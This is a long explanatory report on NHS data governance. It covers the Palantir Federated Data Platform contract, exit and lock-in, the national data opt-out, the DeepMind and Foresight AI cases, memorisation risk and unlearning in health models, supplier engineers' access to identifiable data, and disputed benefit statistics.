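Ministers and NHS England have described the NHS as having more rights over the software than the contract gives it. Gill told the committee that the NHS owns the intellectual property in the tools, and NHS England's explainer makes a similar claim about material that it commissions. Under clause 16, however, software that Palantir writes specially for the NHS belongs to Palantir. The permanent licence is nearly as good as ownership for most purposes, since NHS England can also pass it on to a new supplier. But software written to run on Foundry is of limited use without it unless someone adapts it.

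Matt Hennessy, the chief data and analytics officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box. Customers can use the bank's tools while they are in the vault. If they move to another bank, they keep the contents of their box but lose some of the tools they used to make them, and may never have fully understood how those tools worked. He thought trusts that had relied on spreadsheets before the FDP had gained the most from it but were also the most at risk of lock-in, because they had no older system to return to.

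The data model is the NHS's best protection. Hennessy called it a critical step because a new supplier could start from data already in a common format. Shadbolt warned that Palantir's engineers would have helped to fit the model to their own software, and advised the NHS to obtain a guarantee that it contained none of the company's intellectual property. Bhayat replied that the NHS owned the model and could transfer it. That answers the ownership question, but the NHS would learn how much work a transfer involves only by trying to run the model on other software.

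NHS England lists several other safeguards: the first commitment was for only three years, users can export data at any time, and hospitals' main record systems are separate from the platform. These are real advantages, and a hospital that lost the FDP would still have its patients' notes. Two further safeguards look weaker. NHS England says its own staff build and maintain many of the national products, but Bhayat told the committee there would "absolutely be fewer people" after cuts at NHS England and the regional boards. NHS England has also created a Solution Exchange, where other companies can offer applications for the platform. Shadbolt doubted that it was yet an open market, and applications on the exchange still need Foundry to run.

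*Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), a UK Parliament motion signed by 33 MPs, argues that the subscription model leaves the NHS "without real ownership" and calls for a funded exit plan with a timetable. The contract requires an exit plan, but Palantir is responsible for writing and updating it. In June 2026 the committee's chair, Layla Moran, asked whether the NHS was preparing its own exit plans. Bhayat said a contract review due in early autumn would cover how to leave.

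Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, said that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). The company also says the contract protects the NHS from lock-in. These claims are compatible if the harm would come from losing a better product, but they conflict if it would come from the disruption of switching, because that is a form of lock-in.

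### Greater Manchester's own system

Greater Manchester's integrated care board does not use the FDP because it had already built its own system. The system uses separate technologies for storing, combining and displaying data, so the board can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Hennessy said that, for the board's purposes, the system could match anything the FDP does. It also includes GP and social care records, which the region connected after spending a long time persuading the public and doctors to allow it.

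Hennessy helps to run the system and has an interest in praising it, but he acknowledged its limits. The system serves a regional board that plans services, while a hospital needs to manage beds and operations hour by hour. According to Bhayat, every hospital trust in Greater Manchester uses at least one FDP product, a shared queue for diagnostic tests. Hennessy suggested that some hospitals' own record systems could do similar jobs.

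Other areas, including Leeds, Dorset, Kent and the Thames Valley, also have joined-up systems. The MP Martin Wrigley said these covered at least 30% of the population, a figure Hennessy would not confirm. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of the health department and NHS England, replied that most hospitals had nothing as good as the FDP and that Manchester was unusual.

Greater Manchester therefore shows that a region can do its planning without Palantir and can include GP records if it earns enough trust, but this is not evidence that NHS England could replace the hospital products quickly. Shadbolt thought Britain had the skills to build an equivalent, but called a wholly British system "a stretch" and expected several companies would have to form a consortium.

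### How long an exit would take

Under schedule 8.5 of the contract, NHS England can require Palantir to provide up to 24 months of "termination assistance" after the contract ends. Tom Hegarty (2026) cited this schedule in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove shortly before ministers made their decision that November. He used it to dispute what many people in the 2026 debate assumed, that a new supplier would have to be ready by the end of March 2027. The main contract supports his reading, since it extends the NHS's licence for Foundry through any period of termination assistance.

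It is less clear whether two years would be enough. If NHS England had started a procurement in December 2026 and it had taken 15 months, like the last one, it would have chosen a supplier around March 2028. That would have left about a year of assistance to move at least 139 trusts. Bhayat noted that newer procurement law allows faster methods. Thompson estimated that changing suppliers takes one to three years, depending on the system's size and complexity.

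He also said that, whatever the contract's terms, the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up, leaving hospitals without improvements in the meantime. Gill said that the government had already left other Palantir contracts, including one for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, but that was a single programme, and the FDP is part of daily work in most hospitals.

The NHS is therefore only partly locked in. It has the legal right to leave, its own data and a handover period, but leaving would take money, skilled staff and perhaps two years or more. The longer trusts build on Foundry, the more work it will take to move, so there is a case for testing an exit early even if ministers want to keep the supplier.

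### Why the national data opt-out does not apply

The FDP still includes data about patients who have set the national data opt-out. According to the prospectus, the privacy technology would apply opt-outs, so NHS England expected to need to apply them. Yet in April 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in *NHS*, a written answer to an MP, that the platform had no products "required to apply" the opt-out (Ahmed, 2026). He added that no legal direction had switched it off, and that a data controller would have to apply it if a product's purpose required it.

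In June the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) gave the reason that the platform uses data for direct care "in most cases". People defending the FDP sometimes omit that qualifier and claim that every product supports direct care, which readers can easily check against the platform's list of uses.

The theatre schedule passes the test because a manager who uses the woman's record to find her a slot for surgery is running the service that treats her. Tools that track a cancer patient's appointments or show who is ready to go home also pass, as does inviting a patient for a vaccination. These uses probably account for most of what hospital staff do on the platform.

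National reports on vaccine uptake, comparisons of hospitals' performance and studies of a region's future needs are not direct care. They may improve care, but nobody uses a patient's record in them to treat that patient. NHS England's prospectus calls such work planning, which the opt-out is supposed to cover. By saying "in most cases", the department concedes that direct care does not explain every case.

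The planning products must therefore rely on one of the policy's exemptions. The exemption for anonymous data would cover simple totals. The coded records in the national instance are harder to call anonymous while NHS England holds them, because it also controls the integration tenant where the same patients are identifiable. The exemption for data that a hospital must supply under a section 259 notice is a stronger ground. That exemption needs no special direction, so relying on it would be consistent with Ahmed's answer.

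Integrated care boards cannot issue section 259 notices. A board that relied on section 251 support to use confidential hospital records for planning would normally have to apply the opt-out. Neither Ahmed nor the department told MPs which exemption each planning product uses. They may well be right that no current product has to apply the opt-out, but checking this would mean going through the products one by one.

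The law allows the NHS to offer patients more choice than this. Hennessy told the committee that Greater Manchester honours opt-outs in its joined-up record. On the FDP, the department says that patients may instead object under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, but an organisation can refuse an objection if it shows compelling reasons to continue. Because each trust, each board and NHS England controls its own instance, a patient who wanted to object to all of them would have to contact each one separately.

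## AI built on NHS records: DeepMind in 2015 and Foresight in 2025

In September 2015, long before the FDP, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. The trust defended the project as direct care, but the regulator disagreed. Researchers later trained an AI model called Foresight on records that GPs had supplied for work on Covid-19, and NHS England paused that project in 2025. In each case the NHS had permission to use the records for one purpose, and the dispute was about whether that permission covered building or testing new software.

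### A kidney app and 1.6 million records

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, often after an infection or an operation. Doctors can often limit the damage if they act early. One warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product measured in routine blood tests. DeepMind built a phone app called Streams that compared each new result with the patient's earlier ones and alerted a specialist if the level had jumped. The app applied a formula that NHS England had already issued to hospitals, and it contained no AI.

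The trust began sending DeepMind identifiable records in November 2015. They covered about 1.6 million patients, went back about five years, and included details of admissions, emergency visits and test results. Some would have revealed HIV infection, an abortion or a drug overdose. The trust remained the data controller and DeepMind was its processor. Most patients knew nothing about the arrangement until *New Scientist* reported its extent in April 2016.

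The trust argued that Streams was direct care, so patients had given implied consent. The trust could not predict who would develop a kidney injury, and the app needed old results to compare with new ones. This argument is reasonable for a patient in hospital having blood tests, but much weaker for someone who came in with a broken wrist four years earlier and never returned. Doctors also did not start using Streams in routine care until early 2017, and before that the trust and DeepMind were checking that it worked safely.

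Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, based her objection on that testing period. She accepted that a finished app could support direct care, but told the trust in February 2017 that it had transferred the records to test the app. Patients would not have expected this, so implied consent could not cover it.

In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. The regulator was not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. It also found that the trust had not told patients enough for them to be able to object. The ICO ruled against the trust because a data controller is responsible for what its processor does. It did not fine the trust, but asked it to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit.

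The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Its report focused mainly on how doctors were then using the app, so it did little to justify the original transfer. The lawyers also disputed Caldicott's test, arguing that confidentiality depended on whether the trust's conscience should have been troubled and that patients' expectations were not decisive. The ICO closed the case in 2019.

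The Royal Free broke the rules by using patients' records to test ordinary software. The ICO did not find that Google had trained AI on NHS records, although the affair is often remembered that way. In 2019, DeepMind published an AI model for predicting kidney injury, which it had trained on the records of about 700,000 American veterans.

### Why Prismall v Google failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. He first sued under data protection law but dropped that claim after *Lloyd v Google* (2021), in which the Supreme Court refused to award iPhone users a standard sum without proof of damage to each person. He then sued for misuse of private information, because courts can award damages in such cases for the loss of control itself.

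English law allows one person to represent others who have not joined the case only if they all have the same interest in it. Prismall's lawyers therefore could not rely on anything that applied only to some patients, such as a sensitive diagnosis or distress at the news. They had to show that every member of the group had a claim, even the patient whose claim was weakest.

That patient might have visited the hospital once about a minor complaint. DeepMind would have stored a brief record of the visit securely, and the patient would have suffered no distress. In May 2023 Mrs Justice Heather Williams struck out the claim because she found that such a patient had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than trivial damages.

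The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. The judges accepted that medical information is normally private, but said this could not be assumed for every detail of every record. Some patients, for example, had spoken publicly about their treatment. The judges added that group claims of this type would always be very difficult to bring.

Neither court decided whether the transfer had been lawful. A patient with a stronger case could still sue alone, but the legal costs would probably exceed any damages. Patients therefore depend heavily on the regulator when records are transferred in bulk.

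### How Foresight learns a patient's timeline

Foresight began as a hospital project at King's College London. *Foresight* (2022) describes a system that extracted diagnoses and other medical concepts from the free text of hospital notes and arranged them in order for each patient. The first version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers. The national version uses the codes already in patients' records.

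A simplified timeline for the woman with heart failure might read:

> Female, aged 61 → high blood pressure → ramipril prescribed → Covid-19 vaccination → breathlessness → hospital admission → heart failure

During training, the model processes the first part of a timeline and assigns a probability to every event that could come next. Suppose it gives heart failure a probability of 2% after the hospital admission, and heart failure is the next event in the record. The training software calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the event that happened, which here is about 3.9. It then adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly to reduce the penalty. If the model later gives heart failure 20% at the same point, the penalty falls to about 1.6. Over billions of events, the model learns which conditions and treatments tend to follow which.

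To make a forecast, the model picks a likely next event, adds it to the timeline and repeats the process, much as a chatbot writes a sentence one word at a time. It can generate many such futures for the same patient. If 240 of 1,000 include another admission within a year, the model's estimate of the patient's risk is 24%.

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that researchers at University College London and King's College London used the records of about 57 million people for the national project. The records covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks provided computing power inside NHS England's secure data environment but had no access to the data or the model.

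The researchers had good reasons to want so much data. A hospital may see only a few patients with a rare disease, but a national dataset includes nearly all of them. It also includes ethnic minorities whom smaller studies often miss. At the launch in May 2025, NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said that predicting illness early could allow more preventive care. (NIHR UCLH BRC is a publicly funded medical research centre in London.) There was also some evidence that the method worked. In a test of the hospital version, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, clinicians judged the model's top predicted diagnosis relevant for 33 of 34 invented patients. This result is encouraging, but it is far from evidence that the model improves care.

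Foresight can estimate the likelihood of any event it has learned to recognise. In a conventional study, researchers choose a question and then collect data, but Foresight's developers could train the model first and choose the questions later. This flexibility makes the model useful but hard to fit within a permission that covers only one purpose.

### A Covid-19 permission

Foresight's data included the pandemic GP dataset, which researchers could use only for Covid-19 purposes. The team had access through a consortium set up in 2020 to study Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), runs the consortium.

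NHS England had approved the consortium as a whole, and the centre's board then approved individual projects. medConfidential (2025) counted more than 100 projects that had not gone through NHS England's independent advisers. Foresight, which started in 2023, appears to have been one of them. In its complaint to the ICO, the campaign group noted that the official register of data uses had one entry for the whole consortium, with 49 linked datasets, and did not describe an AI model.

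The researchers held that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. In their 2025 slides, they acknowledged that the data were available only for Covid-19 research. NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and lists wider uses as something for the future. The permitted purpose was also broad. For example, heart attacks among people who missed appointments during lockdown are plausibly an indirect effect of the pandemic.

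The launch publicity gave a different impression because it described predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses across England, and mentioned Covid-19 mainly in connection with vaccination data. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 article about a planned study of teenagers, officials edited web pages to stress the Covid-19 restriction only after the project became controversial. medConfidential also complains that the summary of the launch briefing for journalists, Science Media Centre's *Foresight AI*, omitted the restriction.

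Data protection law alone might not have stopped the project, because it generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The legal direction behind the GP dataset and NHS England's undertakings to GPs set a tighter limit. Whether Foresight stayed within that limit depends on what counts as its purpose. If the researchers used the model only to study Covid-19 and its effects, that use was arguably permitted. But they had already trained it on 40,000 types of event, most of them unrelated to the virus. A promise to ask only certain questions is much easier to break or change than a limit on the training data.

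### The pause and the investigations

GP leaders learned about Foresight from the publicity. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that the joint GP IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP wrote to NHS England in May 2025 to question whether the project was lawful. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed in early June to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

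The committee complained that nobody had told GPs, who were legally responsible for the original records. It did not object to AI research itself. Kamila Hawthorne, the college's chair, said GPs wanted to be sure data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

NHS England defended the project in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It said that approved researchers had worked entirely inside the secure environment, that NHS staff had to check any results before they could be taken out, and that a group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The group does seem to have reviewed the agreement, but the minutes quoted by medConfidential date those discussions to June 2020 and July 2021, about two years or more before Foresight began. The GPs had reviewed the consortium's plans, but there is no public record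 of them reviewing the AI model.

According to medConfidential's complaint, NHS England told its Advisory Group for Data on 5 June that it had suspended Foresight. It also ended the arrangement that let the centre approve its own projects. That day the group gave another study the kind of scrutiny Foresight had not received. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that members declined to support a study of heart valve patients for the time being, partly because the paperwork called it "research" in one place and "service evaluation" in another. They liked the study's purpose but wanted to know which rules applied.

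A week later the group examined the projects the centre had approved but not yet started, and did not support most of them. After the researchers rewrote their applications, the group gave cautious advice on eight projects, including that applications should disclose any plans to create models. This suggests that independent review could have dealt with many of the problems without stopping the research.

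The results of the official investigations are harder to establish. medConfidential complained in July 2025 that the data protection officer had started with the narrowest possible question, and that NHS England was in effect judging its own decisions. The project did not resume, whatever the officer recommended.

The ICO was already considering a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own. medConfidential, itself a complainant, reports that the regulator decided NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not. It says the ICO accepted the assurance that Foresight was a Covid-19 project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential also says that the investigation report does not seem to be public, and ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England in response to a request.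 In the DeepMind case, by contrast, the ICO had published its findings and the trust's undertaking.

medConfidential disputes the decision about HDR UK. It notes that the researchers' own paper tells anyone who wants the data to contact the centre first, and credits one of the centre's leaders with coordinating approvals. A contact address proves little, since many organisations pass on applications that others decide. The centre's published procedures are better evidence, because they say that its board "decides whether each project is approved". But even if the ICO was right, the decision does not help NHS England much. A sole controller is responsible for the use of its data, and NHS England had let another organisation choose the projects.

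### What the 2026 preprint contains

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal, about the national model, which they call Foresight-E. According to the preprint, they had trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full dataset. They had also predicted direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes for a separate group of test patients and calculated overall measures of accuracy.

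None of these results had left the secure environment, because the team had not yet asked NHS staff to check them. The preprint therefore describes a method and an evaluation but gives no checked performance figures. The team says that deploying the model will require "rigorous evaluation in real-world clinical settings", and also discusses using it in real time.

medConfidential asks what the claims at the launch were based on. It says that the researchers must produce checked results, admit that the press release had no basis, or admit that they bypassed the checks. There is a fourth possibility. Much of the publicity described what the model "could" do, and its authors may have relied on the earlier hospital version and general enthusiasm for AI. That would not require anyone to have taken results out improperly. But NHS England went further when it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant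 potential benefits" for healthcare. Without published results, nobody outside the project can check this.

The same problem affects the claim that the model would represent the whole population. medConfidential complains that the preprint's list of data sources omits a dataset that NHS England created to improve its ethnicity records. GP and hospital records also include ethnicity, so the omission does not show that the model lacked ethnicity data. The researchers would need to publish the model's accuracy for each ethnic group to settle the point.

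The training data were pseudonymised, but the British Heart Foundation called them "anonymous" at the launch, and the science secretary, Peter Kyle, called them "anonymised". Pseudonymised data are still personal data, according to ICO guidance quoted by medConfidential, which adds that the preprint includes a diagram of the risk of disclosure.

Foresight was still paused in late 2026. According to medConfidential, HDR UK had not submitted it to the Advisory Group for Data and had instead asked NHS England to let the work move to a secure environment in Wales. The opening of the pandemic data to other research in 2026 did not allow Foresight to resume, because that access covers only patients who have explicitly consented, and nobody had asked the 57 million people in Foresight's training data for consent.

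### Whether a model can memorise a patient

A model memorises a record when it can reproduce details that it could not have worked out from other patients. If someone enters the start of the woman's timeline and the model predicts heart failure, it may only have learned that many people with high blood pressure and breathlessness have heart failure. If it also predicts a broken wrist in a particular August and then a rare liver disease, it has probably memorised her record. Patients with unusual histories are most at risk, because the model has few similar patients to learn a general pattern from.

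Researchers demonstrated the problem in language models first. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some people's contact details. An earlier paper by Carlini and colleagues, *The Secret Sharer* (2019), gave developers a way to measure the risk. They add an invented record, called a canary, to the training data. After training, they rank it by likelihood against similar invented records that the model has never seen. The resulting measure is called exposure:

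exposure = log₂(number of records compared) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Among 1,024 records, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 10, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Ranking 512th gives an exposure of 1, about what chance would produce.

The evidence on health records is more mixed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues used simple methods to try to link patients' names to their conditions in a language model trained on hospital notes, and largely failed. They warned that better attacks might succeed. Their model was also much smaller than current ones and was not designed to generate long passages of text.

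*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested a model more like Foresight, trained on coded hospital records. The model was more likely to reveal a patient's information when the attacker already knew more about that patient. This is partly reassuring, because someone who needs a dozen dated test results to extract one more fact already has most of the record. The greater danger is that a former partner or colleague could use a few memorable events to learn something sensitive.

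Researchers were still developing these tests in late 2026. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) covers how to build audits for models trained on electronic health records (EHRs) and check that the audits work. A companion paper, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), calls for systems that generate artificial patient records to face the same kind of audit as large language models. This is relevant to Foresight, which makes forecasts by generating artificial futures for patients.

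medConfidential's complaint says that the Foresight team had not assessed how it would prove that the model contained no personal data. The researchers' best answer is that the model has never left the secure environment, so an attacker would first need to get in. That is a strong defence for a research project, but it would be weaker if hospitals began to use the model.

It is too late to add canaries to the finished model, but the team could still test it for memorisation. The researchers kept some patients' records out of training to test the model's predictions, so they could compare how accurately it completes those patients' timelines and the timelines it was trained on. Much higher accuracy on the training timelines would suggest memorisation, but a small average gap would not rule it out, because the model might have memorised the records of a few hundred unusual patients without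 much effect on an average over millions.

### Opting out after training

Neither of England's main opt-outs would have kept a patient entirely out of Foresight. A Type 1 opt-out kept her GP record out of the pandemic dataset, but her hospital records could still be included. NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out because of the pandemic exception. medConfidential accepts this as legitimate for Covid-19 work. But if Foresight was not really a Covid-19 project, the reason for ignoring the opt-out largely disappears.

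Staff can apply an opt-out to a conventional database fairly easily by removing the patient's row or leaving it out of the next analysis. A trained model has no such row, because training on the patient's record makes tiny changes to many weights that also reflect millions of other people. Deleting the original record does not change those weights.

The surest solution is to retrain the model without her records. Retraining after every opt-out would be impractical, but developers could exclude the records of everyone who had opted out whenever they trained a new version. Patients would then have to wait, perhaps a year or more, and their opt-outs would not take full effect until the developers deleted the old version.

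Another method is to divide the training data into separate groups and train a smaller model on each. When a patient opts out, the developers retrain only the model for her group. This saves computing power, but each model learns from fewer people, which reduces the advantage of national data. Computer scientists have also developed faster "unlearning" methods that adjust a finished model to remove the influence of particular records, but it is difficult to prove that none of that influence remains.

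Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which caps how much any one patient's record can change the model and adds random noise during training. If a record has had almost no influence, there is little to remove when the patient opts out. But the noise tends to make predictions less accurate, most of all for people with rare conditions, whom Foresight's supporters particularly hoped to help.

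NHS England controls the environment where Foresight is stored, so it can still use the simplest remedy, deleting the whole model. If it had released copies to hospitals or companies, it would have to find each one and rely on the recipients to delete it. This is a strong reason to apply opt-outs before training, even where the law does not require it.

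## The 2026 disputes over Palantir and the single patient record

While Foresight remained paused in 2026, the public argument about NHS data moved to the Federated Data Platform (FDP) and its main supplier, Palantir. Ministers had until December to decide whether to keep the company beyond March 2027. Before they announced their decision, NHS England apologised for wrongly describing who could see patients' records and accepted that its best-known figures on the platform's benefits could not show cause and effect.

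### Who could open the records

The argument about access concerned the National Data Integration Tenant, where NHS England receives data that identify patients and replaces the identifiers with codes. NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (July 2025), which covers the tenant, said that only NHS England staff could see directly identifiable data.

That was wrong. The *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that outside engineers had access too. At the Health and Social Care Committee's June hearing, Martin Wrigley cited the newspaper and said NHS England had stopped requiring engineers to get permission for each project and had given them administrator access.

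Many people wrote to the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, through a campaign called Not With My NHS Data. She replied in a public statement on 3 June that her office and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had both reviewed the assessment and had understood that access was limited to NHS staff with a legitimate need. She wrote of the contractors, "We were not aware of this." She asked NHS England to explain the inconsistency and to consult her promptly about any significant change that might affect public trust.

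According to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*, three Palantir engineers had administrator access to the tenant to support it around the clock, and on 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access to particular datasets or tasks. Some of the 33 were building a tool for hospitals to submit data on virtual wards, which treat patients at home. The tenant held only a few datasets at that stage, including cancer waiting times.

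NHS England said that engineers needed security clearance for this access, which was temporary, and that managers had to reconfirm outside administrators every three months. One of its teams inspected the logs monthly, it said. It also said engineers could see identifiable data but did not do so routinely. It apologised "for any confusion this has caused", corrected the assessment and the privacy notice, and began looking for ways to reduce suppliers' access.

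Engineers may well need this access to repair a system that runs day and night. Neither Byrne nor the MPs at the hearing alleged that anyone had misused a record. But an impact assessment is meant to let reviewers judge the risks before patients' data go into a system, and these reviewers were given a false description. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the platform, told MPs that the FAQ on its website had been correct since January 2024. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, but also means that nobody had noticed the conflict between two public documents.

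The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told the committee she was "very sorry that happened". Later in the hearing she said it "was not a mistake; it was a clarification", then accepted that the wording had been a mistake. Wrigley asked who checked the access logs, and Bhayat said a separate team within NHS England did. Bhayat answered "Correct" when Wrigley asked whether NHS England was auditing itself.

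Byrne, the National Data Guardian, updated her statement on 28 July. NHS England had told her that the engineers' access was technically necessary, but she wrote that her office could not independently verify this. She added that the incident showed how quickly confidence erodes when an organisation breaks the "no surprises" principle.

Byrne also removed a passage of her own, written on 3 June, which said that the NHS was using the platform "solely to support care delivery" and that the national data opt-out therefore did not apply. The health department claimed only that this was true "in most cases". She said the passage was outside the scope of the statement and might have caused confusion.

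Byrne obtained an apology, a corrected document and a count of the engineers in less than two months, using only a letter and a public statement. She could not inspect the logs, test whether the platform needed three outside administrators, or order NHS England to remove any of them. The ICO has stronger powers, but it had reviewed the same assessment without finding the error. Finding it would have required comparing the assessment with the list of account holders.

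### The claim of 111,589 extra patients

The government's case for the platform relied heavily on the number of additional patients treated in operating theatres. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* put this at 111,589 by the end of March 2026 for trusts using the platform's tool for scheduling operations. Ahmed gave MPs a rounded figure in a written answer and attributed the increase partly to better use of theatres.

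The figure was already in dispute that spring. In a Westminster Hall debate on 16 April, according to Hansard's *NHS Federated Data Platform*, one MP urged the government to "mind the gap between expectation and reality". The minister said in the same debate that the platform could deliver benefits of up to £2.4 billion over time.

NHS England calculated the extra patients by comparing each trust's activity after it adopted the tool with its average before. If a hospital performed 1,000 operations a month before adoption and 1,080 afterwards, NHS England would count 80 additional patients a month. But the number could have risen without the new software if the hospital had also hired surgeons, opened a new theatre or still been catching up after the pandemic.

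A comparison with hospitals that did not adopt the tool would help. If similar hospitals went from 1,000 operations to 1,070 over the same period, the estimated effect of the tool is:

(1,080 − 1,000) − (1,070 − 1,000) = 10 operations a month

The other 70 would probably have happened anyway. Even this method, called difference-in-differences, can mislead if the adopting hospitals were already improving faster than the rest, but it is much better than assuming that nothing would have changed without the tool.

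The choice of baseline also matters. Citing an article in the *British Medical Journal*, Wrigley told the committee that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital was measuring its progress against the period just after the pandemic, when hospitals were unusually far behind. A cumulative total also keeps growing while activity stays above the baseline, even if the hospital stops improving. Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* gives an earlier total of 80,923 additional patients, when NHS England was counting 39 trusts. By March 2026, the total had risen by more than 30,000, although the number of trusts counted was the same.

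NHS England reported a second benefit, that staff had asked to remove from waiting lists 87,842 patients who no longer needed treatment. Matt Hennessy, the data chief for NHS Greater Manchester, called such people "ghost patients". Some have died, and others have already had their operation. Removing them gives managers an accurate list, but he warned that the remaining patients will not necessarily be seen sooner.

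### Results at individual trusts

The national total also hid large differences between hospitals. NHS England (2026) released figures for each trust on 2 June in response to a freedom of information request. Foxglove's *Our investigation shows a third of NHS trusts using Palantir’s FDP tools* (2026) reports that 13 of the 41 trusts using the scheduling tool had performed fewer operations than before, with a combined drop of 9,073.

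Tim Squirrell, Foxglove's head of strategy, argued that Palantir could not take credit for the improvements unless it also took the blame for the declines. This is a fair challenge to the company's publicity, but it doesn't show that the software made any hospital worse, since a trust might have lost surgeons or closed a theatre for repairs. Foxglove's figures are also before-and-after comparisons, so they have the same weakness as the total Foxglove was challenging. They do show that adopting the tool doesn't guarantee more operations.

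On 6 June NHS England added a sentence to its online account of the methods, saying it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect" because it had not controlled for other variables. Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* drew attention to the change. On 16 June Foxglove wrote to the Health Secretary, James Murray, asking him to correct ministers' statements and publish results from trusts that did not use the platform. That afternoon Gill told the health committee that the platform "has helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures", but did not mention the caveat.

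Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, was more cautious at the same hearing. Asked if she was sceptical about the benefits, she replied, "I don't think we know yet." She expected results to vary, partly because hospitals would first have to correct errors in their data, and said the effect of such programmes was often hard to judge quickly.

Members of the public and journalists complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, which published its findings on 22 July in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. NHS England told the watchdog that it had never presented the method as proof of causation and had added a sentence to make this clearer. The watchdog welcomed the sentence but understood why many readers saw it as a significant change.

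NHS England agreed to put the warning on its main benefits page, plan the regular release of trust-level results and encourage clear labelling of before-and-after figures in public statements. It also agreed to state that trusts had written the platform's success stories and that NHS England had not verified them. The watchdog said it would monitor how ministers used the figures.

Some complainants had also alleged that NHS England suppressed criticism of the platform. The watchdog was satisfied that NHS England's statisticians were independent, but said it could not comment on the wider culture. The *Financial Times* had reported that staff were warned about speaking out, but Bhayat told MPs that there had been no such warnings.

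Digital Health described more favourable evidence from a study which found that hospitals made better use of their operating theatres with the scheduling tool. A critic quoted in the article called for a review of more trusts that would also examine how often staff logged in and whether they still used older systems alongside the tool. Without that information, researchers could credit the tool with improvements at a hospital where few staff had used it.

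### The disagreement about discharge delays

The evidence on OPTICA, the platform's tool for planning hospital discharges, is more informative because two organisations compared trusts that used it with trusts that did not. NHS England had claimed that trusts using the tool cut the average number of delay days by 13.58% for patients who stayed more than a week.

The Health Foundation, an independent charity, checked this using public data on delayed discharges and a confidential list of the trusts that used OPTICA. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, released the findings in a letter to the statistics watchdog. The Health Foundation (2026) reported that these trusts had been improving gradually before they introduced the tool and continued at about the same rate afterwards. NHS England had cited South Tyneside and Sunderland as a success, with a 37% reduction in delays for very long stays,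 but the Health Foundation found that performance there had deteriorated markedly.

In August an unpublished NHS England report suggested the opposite. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reports that officials had prepared it late in 2025 in response to the Health Foundation's work. They argued that the charity had included many short stays, which OPTICA was not mainly designed to address.

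| Analysis | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's published figure | Trusts before and after adopting OPTICA | 13.58% fall in average delay days for stays over a week |
| Health Foundation | Trusts with and without OPTICA | No meaningful difference in delays or their trend |
| NHS England's unpublished report | Long-stay patients at trusts with and without OPTICA | 14.1–14.9% fall with the tool; 2.9–3.5% rise without it |

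NHS England's objection is reasonable, because an average that includes thousands of short stays could hide the effect of a tool that mainly helps patients with long ones. But officials chose the narrower group after seeing an unfavourable result, and outsiders cannot check whether other reasonable definitions of the group would have led to the same conclusion. As Koopman notes, the report does not establish that OPTICA alone caused the reductions.

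The report's most striking figure is a 28% fall in delay days for patients managed directly through OPTICA. It is also the hardest to interpret, because staff may have been more likely to enter patients whose discharge was already well organised. It is odd that NHS England did not publish the comparison. In July 2026, months after preparing it, NHS England told the watchdog only that it would "continue to consider possibilities" for comparisons with control groups, and pointed out that trusts had adopted the platform at different times.

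Writing for the Health Foundation, Dixon said that staff might value OPTICA and that it might bring other benefits. The evidence so far supports neither NHS England's confident claims nor the conclusion that the tool has failed.

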